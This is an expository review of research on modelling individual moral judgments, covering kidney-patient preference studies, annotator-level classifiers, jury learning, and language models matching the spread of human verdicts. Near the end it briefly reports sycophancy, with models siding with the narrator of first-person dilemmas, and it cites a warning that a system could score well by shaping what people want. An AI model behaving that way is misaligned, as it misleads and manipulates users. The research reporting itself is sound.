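Letting a model learn thresholds barely improved its predictions in one study. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) fitted models to 55 people's judgements of kidney patients. These models could learn a step such as "any dependents or none" before adding up the score. For one participant, the first dependent counted far more than the second, and extra years of life mattered only if the patient had no dependents. The new model correctly predicted 78% of this person's remaining choices, compared with 76% for a model using plain weights. Averaged over all participants, the new models reached about 90% and the plain-weight models 89–90%.

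This is probably because both kinds of formula often favour the same patient, as with the 30-year-old and the 70-year-old. Plain weights can therefore predict most of a person's choices while misdescribing how the person makes them. This error does harm in the few pairs where a threshold determines the choice, and whenever someone asks the program to justify a decision.

### Putting the same case to the same person again

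Marta's 62% means that if she faced the same pair on a hundred separate days, she would choose the drinker on about 62 of them. The 1974 sentencing experiment could not measure this kind of variation in one person's judgments.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people give the same answer when they see the same case again. Participants judged 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their characteristics shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. The results cover 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

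On pairs where nearly everyone agreed, people gave their own usual answer about 99% of the time. On the controversial pairs, they departed from it around 10–18% of the time on average. Some never changed their answer, others split theirs almost evenly, and only five of the 52 were fully consistent on all six pairs.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, found much the same. It recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. These people changed their answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. The figure for the public could be higher, since people who keep coming back and pass every attention check are probably more careful than others.

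Boerstler and colleagues fitted Bradley-Terry weights for each person and used them to score the patients. The best predictor of a changed answer was a small gap between the two patients' scores. This result is partly circular, because the answers used to fit the weights included those to the repeated pairs, but the larger study estimated the weights from other pairs and found the same relationship. The formula also predicts this, since Marta should depart from her usual choice 38% of the time in a 62% case and only 12% of the time in an 88% case.

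Haste does not seem to cause the inconsistent answers. In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, answers that broke with a person's usual choice took longer on all three controversial pairs. On one pair they averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 for the usual answer. Having many differences between the patients was not enough to make answers inconsistent either. In the larger study, the most stable answers came from pairs in which all eight characteristics differed and seven favoured the same patient. People were less consistent when the characteristics split evenly, two against two or four against four.

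Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. In the second study, two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs on average, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. Sixty answers are too few to fit a model precisely, though. Even models of an imaginary person who applied one fixed rule without error agreed on only 89% of pairs, so about half of a person's apparent inconsistency may come from having so few answers. The researchers also used all of a person's sessions when they compared different people, which made those models steadier and narrowed the gap between the 80% and 73% figures.

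### What an individual model can be expected to match

If Marta judges the same file differently on Monday and Thursday, an individual model cannot match both answers, so the natural benchmark is how often she agrees with herself. This rate measures how well someone with her values, her memories and the same file would predict her, because the best available stand-in for that person is Marta on another day. A model that agrees with her 80% of the time does badly if she gives the same answer again 99% of the time, but does about as well as she does if she gives the same answer again 80% of the time.

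A model can still beat this benchmark. Suppose Marta gives her usual answer to a controversial pair 86% of the time, which is close to the average in Boerstler and colleagues' second study. If her answers on different days are independent, the probability that two of them match, because both are usual or both are unusual, is 0.86² + 0.14², or 76%. A model that always returns her usual answer will be right 86% of the time. It predicts her better than her own previous answer does because that answer is sometimes an unusual one.

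For the same reason, a program's consistency is no evidence that it resembles anyone. A revised version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) compares 200 people with a large language model's simulations of them. When retested after two weeks, the people gave the same answer to 80% of general survey questions but made the same choice in only 53% of economic games. When simulations based on interviews with them were run twice, the answers matched on 96% of the questions and the choices matched in 89% of the games.

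Easy questions can also make a model look better than it is. When almost everyone favours the same patient, a program with no data about Marta can predict her answer correctly. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) removes this advantage by subtracting the average answer to each question before comparing what 2,058 people said on two occasions about four weeks apart. The correlation was 0.61. On the paper's assumptions, 61% of the variance in how people depart from the average is stable, and a model of the person could potentially recover it. The other 39% depends on something besides the question and the person. The figure may be different for questions about kidneys, but they need the same correction.

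Instability has a visible cost for individual models. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each of their repeat participants and tested it on answers it had not seen. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. They also trained a small language model, GPT-2, on everyone's answers pooled together, and it did worse than the individual models in every group. So knowing who was judging improved the predictions, even for people who often changed their minds. (Whether the same holds when people label texts instead of choosing patients is a separate question, as is how to combine many such models into one decision.)

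### Error, learning or conflict

Suppose Marta sees the same pair of patients in five sessions. She chooses the drinker in the first three and the non-drinker in the last two. If her changes are slips, the best estimate of her view is the drinker, whom she chose more often. But if she changed her mind because she learned something, the best estimate is the non-drinker. Training a model on all five answers equally treats her changes as slips, even if nobody decided to make that assumption.

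Changes cluster in close calls, but this doesn't settle whether they come from random slips or a small, considered shift in her weights, because either would overturn close calls most easily. The order of the answers is better evidence, since someone who has learned should switch once and keep the new answer, while slips should make the answers go back and forth.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, the 147 most stable people came to rely more on whichever characteristic mattered most to them. They may have been working out their priorities, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. Among the 153 least stable, the weights changed considerably from session to session. In three of four tests, models trained on one session predicted these people's choices less accurately as time passed. If they had only been making slips around a fixed set of weights, the error would have stayed roughly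 level, so something about how they decided was changing. That change need not have been learning, because weights can also drift for no good reason. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone cannot reveal why a particular person changed.

Conflict within a person offers another explanation. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) describes someone who has several priorities and no settled way to trade them off. Its model keeps the evidence for each patient separate, whereas Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the two patients' scores. With Marta's weights, the drinker of 30 has 1.5 in his favour and 1 against him when compared with the non-drinker of 60. A non-drinker of 50 compared with the same man has 0.5 in his favour and nothing against him. The difference is 0.5 in both comparisons, so Bradley-Terry gives the younger patient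 the same 62% chance of being chosen.

In the newer model, a person is in conflict if the difference between the two sides is too small a fraction of their total evidence. For the young drinker that fraction is 0.5/2.5, or 20%, and for the man of 50 it is 0.5/0.5, or 100%. With a cutoff of 30%, Marta is torn in the first comparison and has a clear view in the second. If she must answer, her choice in the first may be arbitrary, but a learning algorithm will treat it as her opinion. In simulations, Flanigan and Si found that letting people report indecision could considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn their preferences.

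They also show how a consistent person can look erratic. Someone who wants heavy drinkers to bear no more than a fair share of the losses might favour a drinker today because drinkers lost the last three comparisons. Her principle applies to the whole series of decisions, but the survey records each pair separately, so her answer looks like a change of mind. Adding the person making the judgment to the input does not help, because the input still lacks what happened to the other patients.

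Their model holds a person's priorities and weights fixed, so it explains wavering without treating it as carelessness, but it cannot account for learning. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) also assumes a fixed preference. It uses a model from psychology in which noisy evidence builds up until the person commits to an answer. If response times are ignored, this model reduces to Bradley-Terry. The evidence model fits the finding that changed answers were slower, but when Cousins and colleagues tried a model of this type on the kidney data, it predicted no better than plain weights.

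*Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the case for learning. It warns that fitting a system to a snapshot of someone's preferences may misrepresent their longer-term values, and that a system could score well by shaping what people come to want. This argument is about what a system should aim for, and it doesn't provide a way to tell which of Marta's five answers are slips and which are second thoughts.

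A learning algorithm can give more weight to Marta's recent answers if her views have changed, or discount answers that look like noise, but somebody must first know which applies. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. Marta might reply that she misread a file in the first week, or that she now thinks heavy drinkers have a weaker claim to a kidney. She might also change her mind again while explaining, as four of the twenty people interviewed did.

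## Training classifiers on each annotator's judgment

The kidney surveys described each patient with a short list of characteristics, and a model could give each characteristic a weight, but online comments have no such list. To build a program that detects offensive, sexist or morally charged text, developers usually pay people, called annotators, to label examples, then train a model to reproduce the labels. Several annotators label each text, and they often disagree.

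When annotators disagree, standard practice is to keep the label that most of them chose. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) explain in *What Majority Labels Hide* that, with three annotators, a comment that two of them call sexist gets the same label as one that all three call sexist, and a model that agrees with the third annotator counts as wrong. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) points out that majority labels can also be inconsistent with one another. If two almost identical insults go to different groups of three annotators, and the first group has two strict members while the second has only one, the first insult may be labeled hate speech and the second not, even if each annotator applies their own standard consistently.

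The mathematics of training a classifier does not require a majority label. The usual training formula expects one correct answer per example, but Sirotkina (2026) notes in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* that replacing this answer with the annotators' actual split takes one line of code. She attributes the convention to annotation platforms that produced a single label per example, a practice most later projects continued.

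The alternative, perspectivism, keeps every label and treats disagreement as information. In its weak form, developers accept that annotators differ and may give some of them more weight, but still produce one label per text. In its strong form, they try to predict the whole spread of verdicts, or each person's own. Sirotkina considers the weak form suitable for factual questions, such as whether a bill passed, and the strong form for evaluations. Keeping every label does not require believing that every annotator is right, so even a moral realist who thinks some are wrong about what is demeaning can accept the practice. Developers can also work out the majority later from the full set of votes.

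### Training on a 6–4 split

The simplest way to keep the disagreement is a soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose each answer. If six out of ten people call a comment offensive, its soft label is 0.6. During training, a formula called cross-entropy measures how far the model's prediction is from the label. With q as the share of people who said "offensive" and p as the probability that the model predicts:

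loss = −[q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)]

For the 6–4 split, a prediction of 0.6 costs 0.6 × 0.511 + 0.4 × 0.916, or about 0.67. A prediction of 0.99 costs 0.6 × 0.010 + 0.4 × 4.605, or about 1.85. The majority label sets q to 1 and reverses the order:

| Prediction | Cost with the soft label | Cost with the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| 0.99 | 1.85 | 0.01 |

Training adjusts the model to reduce this loss, so majority labels push it towards certainty about a comment that nearly half the annotators accepted. With soft labels, the loss is lowest when p equals q. That minimum is 0.67 rather than zero because no single probability can match both the six people who said yes and the four who said no.

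Soft labels do not record who disagreed. Suppose the same ten people label a second comment, and six of them again call it offensive. If they are the same six, the group has strict and lenient members. If they are the four who accepted the first comment and two others, different things offend different people. The soft label is 0.6 for both comments in either case. Training on the ten separate votes without names doesn't help, because their average loss has the same formula as the loss on the soft label. But who cast each vote matters to a moderator whose forum is used mainly by people like the four who accepted the first comment.

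### One output or one vector per annotator

To keep track of who gave each label, a developer can give each annotator a separate output. A language model first turns the text into a long list of numbers, and each annotator has a set of weights that turns those numbers into a predicted label. The language model learns from everyone's labels, while each set of weights learns only from its own annotator's. *Dealing with Disagreements* reports that this design matched or outperformed the usual methods on seven subjective tasks.

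A separate output for each annotator becomes impractical when there are thousands of annotators who have each labelled only a few texts. A developer can instead represent each person by a short list of numbers (a vector) and train one shared function that takes the text and the vector as inputs. People who label alike end up with similar vectors, so the model can use one person's labels to help predict another's, much as a film service recommends what similar viewers liked. In *Beyond Consensus*, Xu and Jurgens (2026) surveyed more than 110 works on annotator disagreement and found that the most successful methods share information between annotators in similar ways, without treating them as identical or unrelated.

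Both designs are individual models. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) tested how much the annotator's identity adds. They used 35,108 tweets that 23 trained annotators had labelled for five moral values, such as care and fairness. For each value, annotators marked whether a tweet expressed the virtue, the corresponding vice or neither. Each tweet had three to eight sets of labels.

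Ren and colleagues compared three versions of BERT, an older language model. One knew nothing about the annotator. Another added a fixed correction for each annotator's general tendency to choose each label, which took only 69 numbers. With a yes-or-no label, such a correction could turn a predicted 0.6 into 0.8 for a strict annotator and 0.36 for a lenient one, but it would shift every tweet in the same direction. The third version gave each annotator a full set of weights, so that two people could respond differently to particular kinds of tweet. The table gives the first version's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. It then gives the points that the fixed correction added, and the further points that came from using individual weights instead:

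| Moral value | Score without annotator information | Gain from fixed correction | Further gain from own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 56.3 | +6.4 | +10.2 |
| Authority | 57.3 | +7.3 | +6.7 |
| Loyalty | 62.1 | +2.2 | +5.7 |
| Care | 67.4 | +2.8 | +4.9 |
| Fairness | 69.7 | +1.4 | +3.8 |
| Average | 62.6 | +4.2 | +6.0 |

The fixed correction, which is like adjusting for a judge's overall harshness, accounts for about two fifths of the improvement. The model did about as well when Ren and colleagues replaced this correction with a simple count of how often each annotator used each label, so the correction does not have to be learned. The rest of the improvement came from the individual weights, so these annotators, like the sentencing judges, differed in more than overall harshness. For example, two of them showed similar tendencies when labelling care but opposite ones when labelling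 fairness.

These labels record what an annotator thinks a tweet expresses, which is not quite a moral judgment. Two people with the same values may still read a sarcastic tweet differently. The experiment therefore shows that annotators differ in stable, learnable ways, but not that their morals differ.

Good models of individual annotators do not necessarily combine into a good model of the group. Ren and colleagues predicted how all 23 annotators would label each tweet, averaged the predictions and compared the result with the combined human label. The version with individual weights did much worse than plain BERT trained on the combined labels. Some annotators had no tweets in common, so the model had to guess how people would judge topics they had never labelled. Averaging the predictions did not cancel out the errors in these guesses.

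*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) tries a compromise, grouping annotators who tend to agree and training on the groups. This beat both majority labels and one model per annotator on several datasets, and required less computation. But a person who usually agrees with a group is assigned the group's judgment even on the one subject where they disagree.

### Choosing the jury

Even with a model of every annotator, someone must decide whose predicted verdicts to use. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) leaves this choice to the person who runs the classifier. A forum moderator might ask for a jury of six men and six women, divided equally among four ethnic groups. The program draws annotators who fit the description, predicts each one's rating of a new comment and averages the ratings. It repeats this many times and returns the median of the averages, so one unusual jury does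 not determine the result.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 online community moderators to compose juries to judge whether comments were toxic. Compared with the annotators of a large existing dataset, these juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. These juries changed the classification of 14% of comments. The individual models also predicted the jurors' real ratings much more accurately than a standard model trained on combined labels, with an average error of 0.62 against 1.05. They predicted the combined labels better too, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41, so the failure Ren and colleagues found is not inevitable.

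Every classifier has a jury in this sense, even if its developers never chose one. If it is trained on majority labels, the jury is whoever signed up to annotate the data. Jury learning makes the choice of jury explicit but doesn't establish which jury is better. Gordon and colleagues suggest including more women and Black jurors because online harassment often targets them, which is a moral argument that the moderator has to accept or reject.

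The program can also calculate the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its decision. A moderator could use this to find out how much a ruling depends on who is on the jury. It is equally useful to someone who wants a particular comment removed and needs a jury that looks reasonable and would remove it. Gordon and colleagues present their method as progress when the user has good intentions.

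### Three ways of learning what is sexist

Bazaid and Zubiaga collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic and used them to compare majority labels, soft labels and separate outputs. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether each comment in it was sexist, using written guidelines. All three agreed on 65.9% of the comments.

The researchers then trained two Arabic language models with each of the three methods and tested them on each dialect and on all three together. Training with soft labels or separate outputs did not clearly change how well the models predicted the majority verdict in any of the 16 comparisons with majority-label training. These two methods, which keep the disagreement, were slightly better at predicting the share of annotators who would call a comment sexist. Averaged over the dialects, the gap between the predicted and actual share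 was about 25 percentage points with majority labels, 24 with soft labels and 23.5 with separate outputs.

The average change from soft labels is small because two larger changes partly cancel out. In most tests, soft labels brought the predictions closer to the annotators on contested comments and took them further away on unanimous ones. This happens when a model's predictions become less confident across all comments. For example, lowering a prediction from 0.95 to 0.8 shrinks the gap from 28 points to 13 if two out of three annotators called the comment sexist, but widens it from 5 points to 20 if all three did.

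A model that had learned where people disagree would be uncertain only about contested comments. One test picks a contested comment and a unanimous one at random and checks whether the model is less certain about the contested one. Guessing would be right half the time. The models trained on soft labels were right 60–66% of the time, and a simple baseline that used only the words in each comment was right 59–60% of the time. Models with separate outputs did no better overall. A platform that wanted to send contested comments to human moderators could not rely on any of these models to find them.

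The small number of annotators may explain part of this poor result. If 80% of Egyptians would call a comment sexist, three randomly chosen Egyptians will still be unanimous about 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³). Many comments with unanimous labels would therefore be contested if more people judged them, and a model that was rightly uncertain about such a comment would score lower.

Scoring against the majority can also hide what kind of mistakes a model makes. Bazaid and Zubiaga prompted OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra with the annotators' definition of sexism, and it scored about as well as the models they had trained. But it tended to label too many comments sexist, including one telling a "sister" that wearing the hijab is a duty for Muslim women, which all three Egyptian annotators had judged not sexist. The trained models more often missed sexism without open insults, such as a statement that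 a wife's duty is to obey and bring up the children. A religious commenter would have more reason to object to GPT-5.6 Terra, while a woman who wants protection from such remarks would have more reason to object to the trained models.

### Telling disagreement from carelessness

Some of the disagreement that perspectivists preserve may be worthless. Annotators do repetitive work for pay, and some may label texts without reading them. A model with an output for each annotator could learn quite accurately which ones do this. Sirotkina lists other sources of disagreement that better design could reduce, such as vague guidelines, overlapping categories and texts that lack context.

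Bazaid and Zubiaga checked for carelessness in two ways. They hid 450 comments with clear answers among the rest, and the annotators got between 95.3% and 100% of them right. They also showed annotators 96 comments again in later batches, and on average people gave the same answer 93.4% of the time.

This second figure can be used to estimate how much disagreement slips alone could produce. Suppose three people have identical views, and each has a probability e of giving the less usual answer to a comment. One of them judging the same comment twice will give different answers with probability 2e(1 − e), and the three will split with probability 3e(1 − e), which is 1.5 times as large. This ratio is the same for every value of e, so it does not matter whether the slips are spread evenly or confined to difficult comments. Self-contradiction on 6.6% of comments should therefore produce a split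 on about 10%, but the annotators split on 34%.

Slips also wouldn't explain why one Moroccan annotator called 55% of comments sexist and another only 33%. Both did well on the clear cases, so they probably had different thresholds for calling a comment sexist. The 10% estimate may be somewhat low, because people may have remembered their earlier answers, and it is based on only 96 repeats. But slips would have to be more than three times as common as estimated to account for all the disagreement.

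Other datasets may not pass this test. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If that rate applied to yes-or-no labels, three people with identical views would split on about 37% of texts, more than the Arabic annotators did. A dataset without repeated questions therefore cannot show how much of its disagreement reflects different standards. (Nor can repeats show whether a changed answer was a slip or a second thought, a problem that also arose with the kidney patients.)

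Strict checks carry the opposite risk of removing people for disagreeing. In a first pilot, Bazaid and Zubiaga recruited by country of residence alone, and some participants' labels differed markedly from everyone else's. One of these participants was of a different nationality, and another had been born and lived outside the region. They then required annotators to be citizens of the country, born there and still living there. That makes sense for a study of how each community judges sexism, but it also means that the 34% depends on who was allowed to join. A platform with users from everywhere would have more disagreement.

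### Demographic facts or past labels

A model of one person's judgment needs labels from that person, which are expensive to collect. Age, sex and politics are cheaper to collect, so it would be useful if they predicted a person's verdicts.

Classifiers trained on individual judgments can predict some differences between groups. Sirotkina trained one on about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 American adults. It predicts which groups, such as Democratic women or Republican men, will rate a new image more favourably. The groups that disagree vary from image to image, so no single characteristic is enough to predict the differences.

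Even a large difference between groups can be a poor guide to how a particular member will judge. Suppose 60% of women and 40% of men call a comment sexist. Among equal numbers of women and men, a program given each person's sex will predict that person's verdict correctly only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a program without that information. Treating a group's average as a fact about its members is known as the ecological fallacy, and Xu and Jurgens warn that using demographic data in models can lead to this error.

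The studies that Xu and Jurgens survey mostly favour past labels over demographic facts, which often add little to a model's accuracy. When researchers trained language models on labels together with demographic data, the models seemed to rely on what was distinctive about each annotator rather than on patterns shared by the group. Xu and Jurgens also cite a finding that people's moral values influence what they find offensive more than their geographic or cultural background does. Ren and colleagues could not compare the two kinds of information because they had no access to their annotators' demographic data.

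Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, compared digital twins, which are large language models that answer questions as a particular person would, on personality questions. Twins given a wide range of a person's earlier survey responses predicted that person's answers better than twins given only demographic facts. Twins given only the responses most relevant to personality did almost as well as those given everything, so relevance mattered more than quantity. The result fits the survey's findings on offensive text, although it concerns personality rather than moral judgment.

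However, a few examples may not be enough to predict an annotator's judgments. Bazaid and Zubiaga gave GPT-5.6 Terra eight of an annotator's labels and asked it to judge whether a comment was sexist as that person would. It made fewer errors in predicting individual annotators' labels in Saudi and Egyptian Arabic than when it was asked only whether the comment was sexist. But in Moroccan Arabic, where the annotators differed most, its error rate rose from 20.6% to 23.7%.

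### Low error without knowing the person

A model can also seem to have learned about an individual when it has only learned what most people are like, as with the kidney patients on whom nearly everyone agreed. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave language models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models answer a 60-question personality test as each person. On openness to experience, which the test scores from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error was 0.50. Scores drawn at random from the general population's distribution had an average error of 0.68, so GPT-4 seemed to have learned something from the posts.

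GPT-4's errors varied widely, though, averaging about 0.2 for the quarter of users with the highest scores, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the quarter with the lowest. Most of these users scored high on openness, so a model that predicted high scores for everyone would do well on average but badly on users with low scores. Two smaller models that were given no posts had an average error of 0.47, slightly lower than GPT-4's with the posts.

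The sample was small and the models were old, and Di Cursi and colleagues acknowledge that newer ones might do better. But Zhang and Ma found a similar problem with more recent models. Across 17 decision tasks, their twins were about 68–72% accurate, but on most questions, the correlation across people between their answers and their twins' answers was weak. On about half the tasks, the correlation was no stronger than chance could produce.

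The same thing can happen with moral labels. In the Arabic data, a program that always gave the majority verdict would match every label on the unanimous comments (65.9% of the total) and two out of three on the contested ones (34.1%). It would be right about roughly 89% of all labels without any information about who was judging. But it would be wrong about every dissenting label, and those are the only ones that distinguish an annotator from the majority. An individual model's accuracy on the dissenting 11% is therefore the only way to tell how much a model that is right 89% of the time has learned about its annotator, if anything.

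## Language models and the spread of human verdicts

In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle released Delphi, a language model that answers moral questions of almost any kind. They trained it on about 1.7 million human judgments of everyday situations. A user types in an action, such as missing a friend's wedding to go to work, and Delphi returns a short verdict, such as "it's rude". Like a classifier trained on majority labels, it gives one verdict per question. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) describes the model, and a journal version appeared in 2025.

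A short verdict doesn't show how far people agree, even when the training data contain that information. Some of Delphi's data came from Social Chemistry 101, a collection of rules of thumb about everyday conduct that includes estimates of how many people would agree with each judgment, from almost no one to everyone. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, used these estimates to pick out 4,678 contested situations from one part of the collection. One situation in their study is buying a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter. Someone who asked Delphi about the puppy would get a verdict with no sign that people disagree.

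Critics objected that Delphi presented some people's opinions as the answer. Talat and colleagues warned in 2022, as Saim and Jiang note, that models trained on such collections risk adopting their labellers' biases. Delphi's developers said it describes how people judge, which is a fair account of how they built it. But the reply "it's rude" leaves out whose judgment it reflects, and a user who asks a moral question will naturally take it as the answer.

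### Three ways to answer when people disagree

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) set out three other aims for a program in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. Suppose again that 55 of 100 nurses would give the bed to the man and 45 to the woman:

- The program can present the range of reasonable answers, by explaining both the case for the man and the case for the woman in one reply. The paper names this aim after the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people accept in public debate.
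- The program can adopt a stated viewpoint. If a user asks it to put urgency first, it chooses the man, and if the user asks it to put benefit first, it chooses the woman.
- The program can match the population's spread. Over many runs, it chooses the man 55% of the time and the woman 45% of the time.

A program can achieve one of these aims and fail at another. A program that explains both sides in every reply never chooses the man, so it never matches the 55–45 split. One that matches the split may show each user only one side.

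All three also require somebody to choose which answers are reasonable, which viewpoints a user may select, or whose spread of verdicts to match. A program that matches a population's verdicts also reproduces its prejudices. If one nurse in ten would refuse the bed to a foreigner, the program would refuse it in one run out of ten.

Matching the spread of human verdicts is the easiest aim to test, because researchers only have to count verdicts. Soft labels train a classifier to match this spread. Sorensen and colleagues reported evidence that training a raw language model to be a helpful assistant can make the spread of its answers less like a population's.

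### 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) measured how closely language models match the spread of verdicts in an online community. They took dilemmas from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, the writer can afford to help pay for a brother's graduate school but has two children and doesn't want to. Commenters reply with a verdict and their reasons.

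The researchers collected 22,451 posts from the second half of 2024 and kept 1,618 of them, with 51,776 verdicts, or 32 per dilemma on average. They gave each dilemma to ten models, running each model as many times as there were human verdicts. In every run, the model had to say whether the main actor's behaviour was morally acceptable. The distance between people and a model on one dilemma is:

gap = |share of people who say "acceptable" − share of runs that say "acceptable"|

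If 16 of 32 commenters think it acceptable to refuse the brother and a model returns that verdict in 27 of 32 runs, the gap is |0.50 − 0.84| = 0.34. OpenAI's GPT-based models averaged the same gap on the dilemmas where commenters split most evenly. When Russo and colleagues pooled the answers of all ten models into a "council", the gap on these dilemmas was still about 0.3. Models matched people well when more than 90% of commenters agreed.

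Averaged over all the dilemmas, the gap was 0.23 to 0.25 for the GPT-based models, 0.22 for the council and 0.29 to 0.34 for the rest. These averages need a baseline. Because the dilemmas are spread almost evenly over five levels of agreement, the gap can be estimated for two very simple programs, one that always gives the majority's verdict and one that returns "acceptable" in half its runs, whatever the dilemma.

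| Commenters in the majority | Gap if the program always sides with the majority | Gap if the program always splits 50–50 |
|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| 60–70% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 70–80% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80–90% | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| 90–100% | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Both programs average 0.25, so by this measure the GPT-based models did about as well as a coin flip, and most of the others did worse. The models had clearly learned something, since they did well on the dilemmas where people agreed, but they cancelled out that advantage by giving one answer too often on the dilemmas where people were divided. The breakdown by level of agreement is therefore much more informative than the average.

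The gap also depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's output. At a temperature of 1, which Russo and colleagues used for their main results, GPT-4o-mini's average gap was 0.25. At 0, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time, it rose to 0.34. The variety in a model's answers therefore comes partly from this setting and need not reflect anything the model has learned about how people differ. The researchers did not ask the models to estimate what share of people would approve. A model could fail the repeated test and still answer that question well, just as a person can be sure of their own verdict and know that half their neighbours disagree.

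Describing the commenters to the model did not help much. In one version, the researchers started each run with an age and a gender drawn from those commenters had mentioned. In another, they gave the model scores for age, gender and politics, inferred from the forums where each commenter posted. The average gaps were 0.29 and 0.27, no better than for the GPT-based models without any description. This fits the evidence from annotators, whose demographics also weakly predicted their individual verdicts.

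### Ten values that dominate the models' reasons

Russo and colleagues also compared the reasons people and models gave. A program extracted 3,783 different value expressions from the comments and the models' answers, some as specific as "emotional well-being of your brother". The researchers grouped these automatically, and five assistants then refined the groups into 60 values, such as autonomy, loyalty and child welfare.

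The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6% of all their mentions, while people's top ten made up only 35.2% of theirs. Nine values appear in both lists, so the most common values were mostly the same for models and people. But the models' mentions were much more concentrated on a few of them, especially autonomy, which made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

A second measure, entropy, shows how evenly mentions are spread over the values within each dilemma. On a scale from 0 to 1, people scored 0.57 and models 0.46. If a score of 1 means that all 60 values are equally common, these scores are equivalent to using about ten values equally often in each dilemma for people, and between six and seven for models.

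However, the 32 comments on a dilemma come from many people, while the 32 answers come from one model run repeatedly. One commenter who answered 32 times might also keep mentioning autonomy. The figures show that running one model repeatedly is a poor way to match the spread of many people's judgments, but not that a model's answers reflect fewer values than a typical person's. Commenters may also express the same value in more varied language than models do, in which case some of the difference could come from how the program sorted the wording.

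### Giving each run a different set of values

To widen the models' answers, Russo and colleagues gave each run its own values to judge by. Their method, Dynamic Moral Profiling, has four steps:

1. Count how often each of the 60 values appears in people's reasons across all the dilemmas.
2. Estimate a separate set of frequencies for each topic. A number called α controls how closely each topic has to follow the overall count.
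3. For each dilemma, draw as many value profiles from its topic's frequencies as there were commenters. A profile might consist of three values with weights that add up to 1.
4. Run the model once with each profile and ask for a verdict guided by it.

In the case of the brother's tuition, the model might be given the values of family (weight 0.5), loyalty (0.3) and responsibility (0.2) in one run, and classify the refusal as unacceptable. In another run, it might be given autonomy and child welfare, and classify the refusal as acceptable. The method relies on the model's ability to answer from a stated viewpoint, and uses many viewpoints to match the spread of human verdicts.

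The average gap fell from 22 percentage points for the council to 8, which the paper reports as a 64.3% improvement. On the most divided dilemmas, it fell from 31 points to 5. The top ten values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. When the researchers replaced the 60 values with six broad "moral foundations" from psychology, such as care and loyalty, the gap did not shrink. Varying the instructions is not enough to narrow the gap, and something about the more specific values seems to matter.

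The method may work less well elsewhere, because the researchers tested it on the same dilemmas whose comments supplied the value counts. On 300 new dilemmas from the forum, the gap fell from 24 points to 11, an improvement of 54.2%. The result also depends heavily on α. The researchers set it to 10, which gave the gap of 8 points, but setting it to 1 gave 18 points and setting it to 50 gave 14.

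The 5-point gap on divided dilemmas is also smaller than chance would normally produce. Suppose 32 people split evenly and a model has a 50% probability of saying "acceptable" in each run. Over 32 independent runs, its share of "acceptable" answers will differ from one half by about 7 points on average. For chance alone to produce an average gap of 5 points, the divided dilemmas would need about twice as many comments as the rest. Other researchers should repeat this result before anyone relies on it, especially because the profiles contain no information about a dilemma beyond its topic.

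### Whether people and models judged the same dilemma

The people and the models in this experiment judged different versions of each case. Commenters read the original post, while the models were given a shorter retelling by GPT-4o-mini. The retelling removed the forum's style so that a model would be less likely to recall the discussion from its training. Russo and colleagues then asked GPT-4o-mini three times whether each retelling still resembled a post from the forum, and kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged.

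The rewriting changed how well models matched people. The researchers measured the mismatch between the models' and commenters' distributions of verdicts, with zero meaning the two were identical. For the original posts, the mismatch was 0.12 when more than 90% of commenters supported the writer, but above 0.35 when more than 90% opposed the writer. The researchers attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to side with whoever is telling the story. After the rewriting, the figures were 0.12 and 0.14. If a first-person account can shift a model's verdicts this much, it may have shifted the commenters' verdicts too, and nobody knows how they would have split over the retellings.

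The published paper tests whether the rewriting kept the meaning. One group read original posts and another read retellings, and both answered questions about who the narrator was, what kind of issue it was, how many people were involved and what act was in dispute. Between 86% and 92% of the second group's answers matched the first group's most common answer. This is good evidence that readers could still follow the story. But the questions did not cover verdicts, and two faithful summaries can still lead readers to judge differently.

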